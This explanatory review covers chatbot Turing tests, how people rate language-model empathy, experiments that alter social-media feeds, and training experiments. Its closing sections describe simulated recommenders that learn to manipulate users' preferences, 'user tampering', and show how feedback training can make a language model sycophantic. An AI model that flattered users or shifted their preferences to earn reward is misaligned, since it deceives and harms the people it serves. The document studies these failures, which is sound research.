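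The earlier test by Jones and Bergen in 2023, in which each judge talked to a single witness, had similarly uneven results. ELIZA passed as human in 22 per cent of its games, compared with 20 per cent for the best of several versions of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 passed in 6 to 49.7 per cent, depending on its instructions. The most successful instructions were to type mostly in lower case, misspell words, swear now and then and be bad at maths. In small side experiments, versions instructed to make more mistakes generally did better. Judges recognised real people as human only 66 per cent of the time.

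*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports a later, better controlled test with one witness per judge, in which GPT-4 passed in 54 per cent of games and ELIZA again in 22 per cent. ELIZA's score has hardly changed across three tests, while the scores of language models have ranged from almost nothing to well above half. Capability clearly matters, since no instructions could make ELIZA play a witty twenty-year-old, but it did not help much until someone told the model how to act.

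Jones and Bergen wrote the persona themselves and chose it after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concluded that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. The persona is largely a tactic that people wrote rather than one developed through training, though the model supplied the sentences.

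The judges' questions also affect how impressive the result is. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk about daily activities or personal details, and in half they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. Only 12 per cent of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning. Questions about human experience were among the least effective, perhaps because the models' training text contains many descriptions of falling in love or feeling the wind. Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a known trick for making a language model drop its instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

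### Longer games and newer models

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen also ran 396 fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. According to Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human*, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59.3 per cent of the time. That is lower than GPT-4.5's 73 per cent in the five-minute games, but both the model and the length of the game had changed, so the comparison cannot show whether extra time helped the judges. Within the five-minute games, judges detected LLaMa more often in longer conversations and ELIZA less often. The ELIZA result may only mean that judges who recognised it at once ended the game early.

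A Finnish test addresses more directly whether the model needs people to supply the tactic. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that human players received and asked it to write its own instructions for playing the human. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the other witness's. They expected it to fail because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language that a model mostly learns from, and because earlier research had found that even the children of Somali immigrants, who had grown up in Finland, struggled to pass as majority Finns in a similar game.

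In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided. Many judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human, and when they judged by language they were wrong more often than right. They did somewhat better when they asked about memories, tastes and feelings, or probed for known weaknesses of language models.

This weakens Bergen's point, at least for newer models, because here the model wrote the character as well as the lines. But with only 36 games, the result is also compatible, by the usual statistical margin, with judges who are right about twice as often as they are wrong. Segersven and Henttonen did not include ELIZA or a version of ChatGPT without the instructions, so their test cannot show how good the judges were or how much the self-written character contributed. They also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which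 the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

In early 2026, people still seemed able to recognise machines by their speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested systems that listen and answer aloud, human judges correctly told humans from machines about 73 per cent of the time.

### How people rate written empathy

To pass a Turing test, a machine has to be mistaken for a human. Most people who turn to a chatbot for comfort know they are talking to a machine, and they care more about how good the reply is. Researchers usually test this by collecting messages from people in distress, getting replies from both people and language models, and asking raters how empathic each reply is.

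Language models consistently score higher than people in these comparisons. Ong and colleagues pooled 19 results in a 2026 meta-analysis and found that the models' replies were rated higher by about half a standard deviation on average (*g* = 0.54). If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen reply from a model would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 65 times in 100. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 19 results favoured the models, and adds a similar result from replies to 101 Reddit posts. Three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, and human writers with a background in psychology averaged 3.71. Length does not explain the gap, because the human replies were as long as those from one model and longer than those from the other two.

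Gueorguieva and colleagues then examined what the replies contained. They defined ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person wrote, validating their feelings, giving advice and disclosing a similar experience, and marked where each one occurred. This turned every reply into a string of letters, in which they could search for patterns. The commonest opening was

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

where X is an expression of emotion, P a paraphrase, V validation, E encouragement, A advice and I information. A question mark means that the item may be absent, and a plus sign means one or more items from the bracket in any order. Suppose a user writes that their father has died. An invented reply that fits would be: "I'm so sorry (X). You've lost someone who was always there (P), and it's natural to feel adrift (V). You will get through this (E). Try to eat and sleep regularly (A)."

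The full template goes on to alternate reassurance with more advice. It, or a shorter version that covered the entire reply, matched 83 to 90 per cent of the replies from the three models. To check that they had not just fitted the pattern to their own data, the researchers tried it on nearly 3,000 replies from three other models. It matched 60 to 83 per cent of those replies and covered most of the text in the ones it matched.

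People's replies were less predictable. The template matched 40 per cent of replies from the writers with psychology backgrounds and only 6 per cent of highly rated Reddit comments, partly because 68 per cent of the Reddit comments included something about the writer's own experience, which the template doesn't cover. In the first set of replies, no model claimed to have been through anything similar. The comparison is also uneven because only the models had a 150-word limit.

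Language models follow a different kind of template from ELIZA's. ELIZA inserted something the user had typed into fixed wording, whereas the models vary the wording but repeat the same sequence of moves. If two grieving users changed places, the paraphrases would change, but the sequence would probably stay the same. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's template, but as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, nobody wrote the models' sequence. It is a learned tactic that is apparently popular and fits the individual fairly loosely.

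DOCTOR also relied heavily on questions, because it could produce little else. In the first set of replies, at most 11 per cent of the language models' responses included a question. Each response was a single turn, and the models' output may include more questions in a real conversation. The format may also have favoured the models because raters judging separate replies are unlikely to tire of the template, whereas someone who read it every evening for a month might.

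### When the reader knows that a machine wrote it

In these comparisons, raters often do not know who wrote what. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation of their own, then showed them a reply from Microsoft's Bing Chat or from a person. According to Festor and colleagues, Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, provided that the readers believed a human had written them. Learning that a reply came from a machine reduced the effect.

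Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, also asked people to share an emotional experience, then varied whether they were told that a person or an AI system had written the reply. People saw less empathy in replies they thought came from an AI system. The loss seemed to come from two of the three kinds of empathy, sharing the person's feelings and caring about their welfare. This makes sense, because the text alone is poor evidence of either, and the label tells the reader whether a person wrote it. Given the choice, participants were willing to wait significantly longer for a person's reply instead of getting one from an AI system at once.

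In two experiments by Festor and colleagues, labelling advice as AI-written lowered its ratings in only one. They took 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and 50 by GPT-4 that earlier raters had found especially human, and labelled them as written by a person or by an AI system, regardless of who had written them. In the first experiment, with 641 people, some saw no label. GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human advice for quality, for recognising feelings and for motivation to help, whatever the label said, and the label had no significant effect. In the second experiment, with 500 people and a label on every page, advice labelled as AI-written scored lower for quality (3.60 against 3.91 out of 5) and for emotional empathy (3.08 against 3.41).

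Festor and colleagues interpret this as limited evidence of a bias against AI-labelled text. That may be a little too cautious, because a small penalty for the label looks real. Several effects of the label fell just short of their strict threshold for significance, and in the first experiment all eight average scores were lower under the AI label than under the human one. Almost a third of the original participants, whom the researchers excluded from the analysis, could not recall their instructions afterwards, so the label may not have made much impression.

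Even so, the text mattered more than the label. In the second experiment, quality ratings differed by about half a standard deviation between GPT-4's advice and people's advice, and by about a quarter between the two labels. In the first experiment, when the labels were true, GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice for quality (3.91 against 3.64) but lower for sharing the reader's feelings (3.23 against 3.46).

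Festor and colleagues' results may differ from earlier research partly because they asked people to judge advice for somebody else. People in the other two studies had just described a painful experience of their own, which probably made them care more about whether anyone was really sorry for them. But the preferences people state in advance are not a reliable guide. Festor and colleagues describe an experiment by Osborne and Bailey (2025) in which people rated ChatGPT's advice more highly even on subjects where they had said they would rather hear from a person.

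The labelling experiments are a rough version of the scarecrow test for deception. A language model keeps most of its advantage in recognising feelings when readers know that it wrote the text, so it does not need to deceive anyone to have that advantage. But readers who know this lose some of the comfort of being cared for. A service that let its users think a person was writing would provide that extra comfort through a false belief. A hand-written script could do the same, as people's conversations with Shechtman and Horowitz's program showed.

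This evidence doesn't show how much more comfort a language model gives than a script. The Turing tests put ELIZA and language models in front of the same judges, but the judges were trying to identify the machine rather than seeking help. Klein, Bickmore and their colleagues compared a warm script with colder versions of it, and the studies of written empathy compared language models with people. A 2025 clinical trial by Heinz and colleagues, in which a generative therapy chatbot appeared to reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety, compared the chatbot with a waiting list. A direct test would randomly assign distressed people to a good script or a language model, tell them truthfully which they had, and ask how they felt some weeks later.

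## Experiments that change what a feed or recommender shows

Researchers can use random assignment to study feeds as well as conversations. They can show groups of people different selections from the same pool of posts, then compare what each group saw, what it came to think and how it felt about its opponents. An *exposure effect* is a change in what people see, and an *attitude effect* is a change in what they think or feel. In experiments, changing a feed often has a large exposure effect but no attitude effect.

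### Five rules for picking three posts

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested curation rules that need only simple counting. They first had 497 Americans vote on 72 short posts about six topics, with equal numbers for and against each claim. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether all public bathrooms should be gender neutral. The other three were forecasts that nobody could yet check, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. People had a 57 per cent chance of upvoting a post that matched their own view and a 24 per cent chance of upvoting one that didn't. More toxic posts received more votes, counting both upvotes and downvotes.

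Another 995 people then rated their belief about each topic from 0 to 100, saw three posts about it, and rated their belief again. One of five rules chose the posts:

- Random: any three of the 12 posts on the topic.
- Engagement: the three with the most votes, whether up or down.
- Personalised engagement: the three with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
- Bridging: the three with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
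- "Intelligence-based": the three with the most upvotes from the other side and passes from the reader's own side, in the hope of showing people facts that their side neglects.

Readers under the personalised engagement rule gave posts more upvotes and fewer downvotes, and found them more insightful, than readers under any other rule. But on average, personalised engagement led to less agreement on the opinion topics and less accurate forecasts than any other rule.

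Burton and colleagues drew 10,000 overlapping groups of 100 from the readers under each rule and calculated how often a group under one rule did better than a group under another. If two rules are equally good, each should win about 50 per cent of the time. Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement 65 per cent of the time, but beat random selection only 35 per cent of the time. The intelligence-based rule beat personalised engagement on individual accuracy 72 per cent of the time. It beat plain engagement only 25 per cent of the time, even though readers found the plain engagement posts the least civil.

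These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Each rule had only about 200 readers, so results for groups of 100 drawn from them vary about as much as the full results would if the researchers repeated the experiment with new readers. A rough calculation suggests that if two rules were equally good, luck alone would produce an average of 65 per cent or more over three topics about one time in five. The evidence that readers enjoyed the personalised feed is therefore firmer than the evidence that it harmed their beliefs. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), the later conference version, reaches the same conclusions. Lorenz-Spreen says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* that the team deliberately tested highly simplified algorithms.

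### News filtered by political leaning

For *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (2025), Ludwig, Müller and colleagues built a working news recommender and tested it on 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. All the articles were about migration. In an earlier survey, people of known political leaning had given star ratings to short previews of the articles.

The like-minded version of the recommender combined articles that people of the reader's political leaning had rated well with articles similar to the reader's earlier choices. It measured similarity with a standard formula that compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. A balanced version replaced half of the suggestions based on political leaning with articles that people of other leanings had liked. A control group got random articles. Everyone read five articles, choosing each from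 a list of six.

What people read changed a great deal. Under the like-minded version, left-leaning Americans read an average of 4.5 articles that their side had liked, compared with 1.2 under random selection. But they also read 4.4 under the balanced version, because they kept choosing those articles from a mixed list. The balanced version clearly reduced such reading only among right-leaning readers, from 4.8 articles to 2.0 in the United States.

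Attitudes changed much less. In both countries, the like-minded version made politically moderate readers' opinions on migration somewhat more extreme. The regression estimates imply a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation for readers at the political centre, shrinking to almost nothing for strong partisans. The difference between moderates and partisans was not statistically significant, so Ludwig and colleagues' conclusion that the effect is confined to moderates is uncertain.

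The like-minded version had no detectable effect on *affective polarisation*, which is hostility towards the other political side. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In Germany, the balanced version lowered affective polarisation by about 5 or 6 points among centrists, compared with random articles, but raised it among the most extreme readers. It had no significant effect in the United States. All these measurements came straight after the reading, so they don't show whether any change lasted.

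### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used real output from YouTube's recommender, which is a trained system. They built a site that looked like YouTube and showed people real videos, each with a list of recommendations to choose from. Some people got ideologically balanced lists and others got lists the researchers had slanted. In four experiments on two policy issues, with just under 9,000 people, the slanted lists had no detectable polarising effect in the short term.

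This is good evidence against the idea that an evening of partisan recommendations radicalises ordinary viewers. But the exposure was small, at roughly 14 recommendations per person (about 130,000 in total), and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out long-term effects or effects on small, vulnerable groups. They also argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who blame algorithms for polarisation. That seems fair for claims about mass radicalisation, but less so for claims about slow change over several years.

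*Can Randomness Fix Social Media?*, from the ROC HCI research group at the University of Rochester, describes other experiments, in which people did often move closer to the views they kept seeing. Adding more random items to the recommendations weakened this effect. In the click-counting model, random items had a similar effect on the feed itself.

### Facebook and Instagram with the newest posts first

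During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the trained ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a newest-first feed for some consenting users for three months. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook.

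Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that on Facebook, a newest-first feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. Yet users with this feed were not significantly less hostile to the other party, or less divided on the issues, than those who kept the ranked feed.

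The partisan balance of the Facebook feed hardly changed, however. Content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent, and content from sources on the other side fell from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. Under either feed, users saw about 2.6 like-minded items for each opposing one. The trial therefore could not show much about what happens when a feed becomes more balanced.

A companion trial tested this more directly by showing users less content from like-minded sources. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a podcast episode with Guess, reports that attitudes did not change. Attitudes also did not change in a third trial, which removed reshared posts.

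In a letter to *Science*, five social scientists questioned how far these findings apply to ordinary times (Jackson, 2024, *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*). They pointed out that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the comparison group may have seen less untrustworthy content than usual for part of the trial. The objection applies most strongly to the finding that the ranked feed contained less of this content. It also affects the polarisation result, because a ranking that normally increases hostility might not have done so during those weeks.

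*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, explains that Meta could reject study designs only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor findings. This agreement did not stop Meta from changing the ranking while the academics were studying it. In *Seeing Like a Newsfeed*, the political scientist Kevin Munger questions how much anyone can learn about "social media" from the last weeks of one high-profile election.

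### Switching X's ranking on and off

Most Facebook users in the trial had used a ranked feed for years before the researchers removed the ranking. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested turning the ranking on. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on one or the other, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and the experiment moved some of these users to the ranked feed.

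The table shows the effect of each switch, in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
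| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, they found that switching on the ranking moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That is a small shift for any one person but could matter in a close election. Switching the ranking on or off had no detectable effect on party identification or affective polarisation.

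X's ranked feed contained fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological one (11 per cent against 27) and more from political activists (27 per cent against about 22). It also contained more conservative posts. These made up 9.3 per cent of the political content in Democrats' ranked feeds and 5.4 per cent in their chronological feeds. The ranking therefore made Democrats' feeds slightly more mixed, although it also favoured activists from each user's own side. It moved opinion mainly by showing everybody more conservative posts, which does not fit the idea of an echo chamber very well. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, who were probably readier to accept what they saw.

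Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two switches to how users responded. People who got the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and a follow stays in place until the user cancels it. If these people had looked at their chronological feeds after the seven weeks, they would have found 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched. Turning the ranking off for a long-standing user therefore does not undo the follows it encouraged. This may also be why the Facebook trial found no change in attitudes.

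The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because nobody in the experiment had the ranking switched on and then off again. Instead, the experiment switched it on for some users and off for others. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the two groups may also have differed in ways that the survey missed.

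### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that reordered posts after X's algorithm had ranked them. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a large language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

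The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension rearranged feeds only during the last seven days. In one trial, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Each trial had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

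The day after the experiment ended, people in one trial who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer than their control group. In the other trial, people who had seen more hostile posts felt 2.5 points colder than theirs. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the published version, reports a change of two points. The margins of error are wide, and either result alone would be only moderately convincing, but two separate trials with opposite treatments and opposite results are stronger evidence. Most participants also noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

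Oddly, a 23 per cent increase had about as large an effect as a 91 per cent cut. Perhaps a few prominently placed insults that match readers' politics affect them more than typical hostile posts do. The margins of error are also wide enough that the true effects may differ in size.

In short surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness changed by roughly 4 to 5 points out of 100, but the survey after the experiment no longer showed these changes. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. They measured the change in warmth after one week and did not measure how long it lasts.

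### How exposure can change while opinions stay the same

The two experiments on X may have had different effects on hostility because they changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues rearranged posts for one week, removing almost all of one kind, chosen because earlier research linked it to hostility, and hostility changed. The other experiment switched on the whole ranking for seven weeks, which brought in activists, conservative posts and a lot of entertainment together, and hostility did not change. Some of these additions may not affect how people feel about the other party, or their effects may offset one another.

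Ludwig and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in the Facebook trial. They think a rise in hateful and untrustworthy content could have cancelled any benefit from removing the political filtering. This explanation fits only part of the evidence, because Guess and colleagues found that uncivil content on Facebook fell.

Readers' other sources of news also dilute a feed's influence on their opinions. Suppose a feed supplies a fifth of what a reader learns about politics, and its content shifts by 10 percentage points towards one party. Her total information then shifts by 2 percentage points. If switching all her information from one party's material to the other's would move her opinion by 20 points on a 100-point scale, the change in the feed moves it by 0.4 points. These numbers are invented, but they show how much smaller the change in opinion can be than the change in the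 feed. If opinions in the population had a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial would need about 60,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this effect.

A finding of no significant change therefore limits how large the effect can plausibly be, but doesn't show that it is zero. The larger trials are hard to reconcile with the claim that ranking quickly makes most users much more extreme.

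### Longer periods and whole networks

Many critics say that experiments lasting a few weeks are too short. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* gives this as a possible reason why the X experiment changed opinions on current issues but not party loyalty, which may take much longer to shift. The objection is reasonable for loyalties people have held since their youth, but less convincing as a general defence of the filter bubble hypothesis, since Piccardi and colleagues found a change in hostility after a week. Small effects might build up over years, level off, or fade as users get bored. These experiments cannot show which of these happens, so the claim that effects slowly accumulate needs other evidence.

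A harder problem is that researchers change the feeds of individuals, while a platform's ranking affects everyone at once. If a ranking rewards insults, politicians may learn to write more of them, and a user who follows those politicians will still read the insults in a chronological feed. Her friends will also share posts that the ranking showed them. Burton and colleagues call this spillover, and it can make the two groups in a field experiment more alike than users would be on two separate platforms. A trial that compares individuals can completely miss the change in what people write.

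Researchers can change every feed at once in a simulated network, but only with invented users. Experiments in which people leave a platform come closer to removing its whole influence on them. According to Gauthier and colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. But they gave up their friends' posts as well as the ranking, so researchers can't tell from the result which of the two had been polarising them.

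### Trained ranking compared with simple rules

The X experiment comes closest to comparing a trained ranker with a simple rule, because one of its feeds put the newest posts first, which takes one line of code. Switching people from that feed to the trained ranking changed their opinions on current issues. The Facebook and Instagram trial compared the same two kinds of feed, but it only switched people from the ranked feed to the newest-first one, and it found no significant change in attitudes.

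A chronological feed is a weak baseline, though, because it ignores what anyone likes. Posts in X's ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological one. A simple list of the most-liked posts would also have favoured popular activists over news organisations with smaller audiences, and might have had a similar political effect. The ranked feed also showed posts from accounts that users didn't follow, which a simple formula can do too.

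Comparing effect sizes across experiments doesn't settle whether more advanced algorithms have larger effects. Ludwig and colleagues' fairly simple recommender moved centrists by about a fifth of a standard deviation, more than X's ranking moved its users. But Ludwig and colleagues asked people about a single topic immediately after they had read five articles on it, while the X experiment covered several topics over seven weeks of ordinary use.

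In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the language model recognised hostility in posts it had never seen, which a click counter cannot do. But the researchers chose the eight attitudes and decided whether to move the posts up or down, so the model carried out a tactic that people had written. They found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An engagement ranker might therefore show more hostility simply by showing more politics, and a program that only counted clicks could do the same. None of these experiments had a trained ranker and a click-counting formula rank the same posts for comparable groups of people, so they don't show whether training makes a feed better at changing minds.

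## Training experiments: systems rewarded for users' reactions

Training experiments can show where a system's tactics come from, which the experiments on feeds could not do because they tested existing rankings. Researchers choose a reward, train a system on it, and compare the system's behaviour before and after.

Weizenbaum wrote every sentence template that ELIZA used. Someone who trains a system on reward instead writes a scoring rule, such as one point per click, and a procedure that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If annoying a user raises the score, training may make the system do it more often, even though nobody programmed it to annoy users.

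A good deal depends on how far ahead the score looks. Engineers commonly add up rewards as

total = *r*₁ + γ·*r*₂ + γ²·*r*₃ + …,

where *r*₁ is the reward for the next recommendation, *r*₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The number γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0, only the next click counts. If it is close to 1, a later click counts almost as much as an immediate one, and it can pay to lose a click now in order to gain several later.

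### Russell's claim about feeds

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks that feeds already do this. In an interview, the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he says that sending people what they like gets a feed fewer clicks than sending them a chain of content that changes them so that they click more readily on whatever comes next. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he stresses how little code this takes.

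In a hypothetical example, a feed has 30 articles to show a left-leaning reader, who clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. Each right-wing article irritates her enough to raise her click rate on left-wing articles by 5 percentage points, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. If the feed shows her only left-wing articles, it gets 12 clicks on average. If it shows her seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones, it gets about 18. A system rewarded for total clicks across all 30 articles might learn to do this, but one rewarded only for the next click would not, because showing a right-wing article first reduces the expected clicks on that article by 0.3.

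Russell's claim therefore holds only if the algorithm is rewarded over many steps and users' tastes change in ways that increase that reward. He says the algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", and the companies hold the data that could settle the matter.

### Two simulated recommenders

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender in a setting much like the example. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Whenever partisan users were shown an article from the other side, a rule increased their preference for articles from their own side. The recommender had no data on users' politics, only on how many articles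 it had shown from each source and how many clicks those articles had received.

They trained it with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total reward that will follow each possible action in each situation. The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing the response to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which earned few clicks, and in the second half it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom the polarising rule did not affect. It used the same strategy with partisan users it had not encountered in training.

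Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". Their test for it, which doesn't refer to intentions, compares the real system with one produced by the same learning process in a world where recommendations don't affect what users later prefer. If the two systems would make different recommendations in at least one situation, the real system is exploiting its influence on users.

The program is tiny by current standards, choosing among three actions based on six counts, yet it learned to irritate users first and satisfy them afterwards without being told to. Kasirzadeh and Evans did, however, write the rule that made irritating users rewarding. They based it on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but real readers respond less uniformly, as the German half of Ludwig and colleagues' news experiment showed.

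A much cruder program also did about as well. It recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck to whichever source had the highest click rate by then. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a mostly harmless one earned similar rewards. But if manipulation gained so little in an environment built to reward it, the gain on a real platform might be too small to distinguish from noise during training.

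Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested the idea with different assumptions. In their simulation, users' tastes and items are both directions on a circle, and a user gets more from an item the closer it is to their taste. Users gradually shift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with tastes in some parts of the circle also choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more reward by moving other users' tastes there.

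One recommender maximised engagement at the next step and another maximised it over the long run. The long-run recommender moved users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them in one small region. The next-step recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but much less. With random recommendations, tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

Carroll and colleagues then separately scored the items users had picked against the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

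| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the next-click one, but its users ended up with nothing of value as judged by their original tastes. The recommender in the last row was rewarded for all three measures together, which in effect penalised it for changing people. It scored well on those measures, as expected, because it had trained on them. But it got about 30 per cent less engagement than the unpenalised version, and slightly less than the next-click recommender, so a company that competes for attention would need some other reason to adopt it.

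In practice, nobody can observe a user's tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated click histories. The penalty still worked with those estimates. Deciding which changes to penalise is harder. As Russell points out, reading a good newspaper also changes a person's preferences, and people whose opinions a feed has changed generally think their new opinions are right.

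Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that a recommender optimizing for the long run would act on its incentive to change people, and that real settings may not have this property. Both simulations show that training can find such a tactic when it earns more reward, but not that the tactic earns more reward with real users.

### Has it happened in a live feed?

Nobody appears to have demonstrated that deployed recommender systems manipulate users' preferences. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of such influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Companies do use the kind of training that Russell worries about, and Kasirzadeh and Evans name Facebook as an early adopter. But many feeds may not take users' future behavior into account, as his argument requires. The formula that X published, for instance, adds up the predicted reactions to one post and has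 no term for what the user will do later.

There are also simpler ways to raise future clicks. If a video site introduces someone to a long-running series, she is likely to watch later episodes, even if nothing about her has changed except that she knows the series exists. Showing people more of what they already like is easier still. A system would probably exhaust these gains before it detected the small, delayed benefit of making someone more extreme.

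In their 2023 review, Stray and colleagues concluded that every link in the loop from clicks to recommendations to beliefs and back probably exists in some form, though the effects tend to be small or dependent on context. The studies had measured clicks, content and beliefs in such different ways that nobody could combine their results to trace the whole loop. The only study the reviewers knew of that covered the whole loop for a recommender was a simulation.

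A large randomised experiment on a real platform comes somewhat closer. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a temporary content moderation campaign with an unplanned side effect. The recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign prompted and shifted users' feeds between categories of content. Engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. A live recommender can therefore turn a passing change in behaviour into a lasting change in what people see. However, the original change here came from a campaign that people designed, whereas Russell claims that the recommender itself learns to cause such changes.

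### From a rater's taste to a model's habit

A feed can influence people only through a series of posts that others wrote. A language model writes its own text, so a single reply can contain a complete tactic, and training doesn't need to look many steps ahead to find it. The usual form of training on human feedback works like this:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message.
2. A paid rater picks the better one.
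3. Engineers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict such choices. It gives each reply a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).
4. The language model writes many more replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A penalty usually discourages the model from straying too far from where it started.

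Suppose a user submits a weak poem and says it is ready to publish. One reply agrees, and the other points out the faults. Raters are in a hurry, and 60 per cent of them prefer the reply that agrees. To match their choices, the reward model has to score agreement about 0.41 higher. If training then strikes the best possible balance between reward and penalty, it multiplies the odds of agreeing by

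(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. A model that used to agree with such users 20 per cent of the time will agree 27 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 94 per cent of the time if β is 0.1. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. Four raters in ten preferred the honest reply, and with a weak penalty it almost disappears. Nobody asked for flattery at any stage, and no single rater need have liked it very much.

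How much real sycophancy comes from this process is still somewhat unclear, according to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The paper cites earlier research that found sycophancy in language models and some evidence that training on human feedback contributes to it. But a model may also learn sycophancy from its initial training text, which contains many examples of people agreeing with one another.

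### Simulated users with thumbs up and thumbs down

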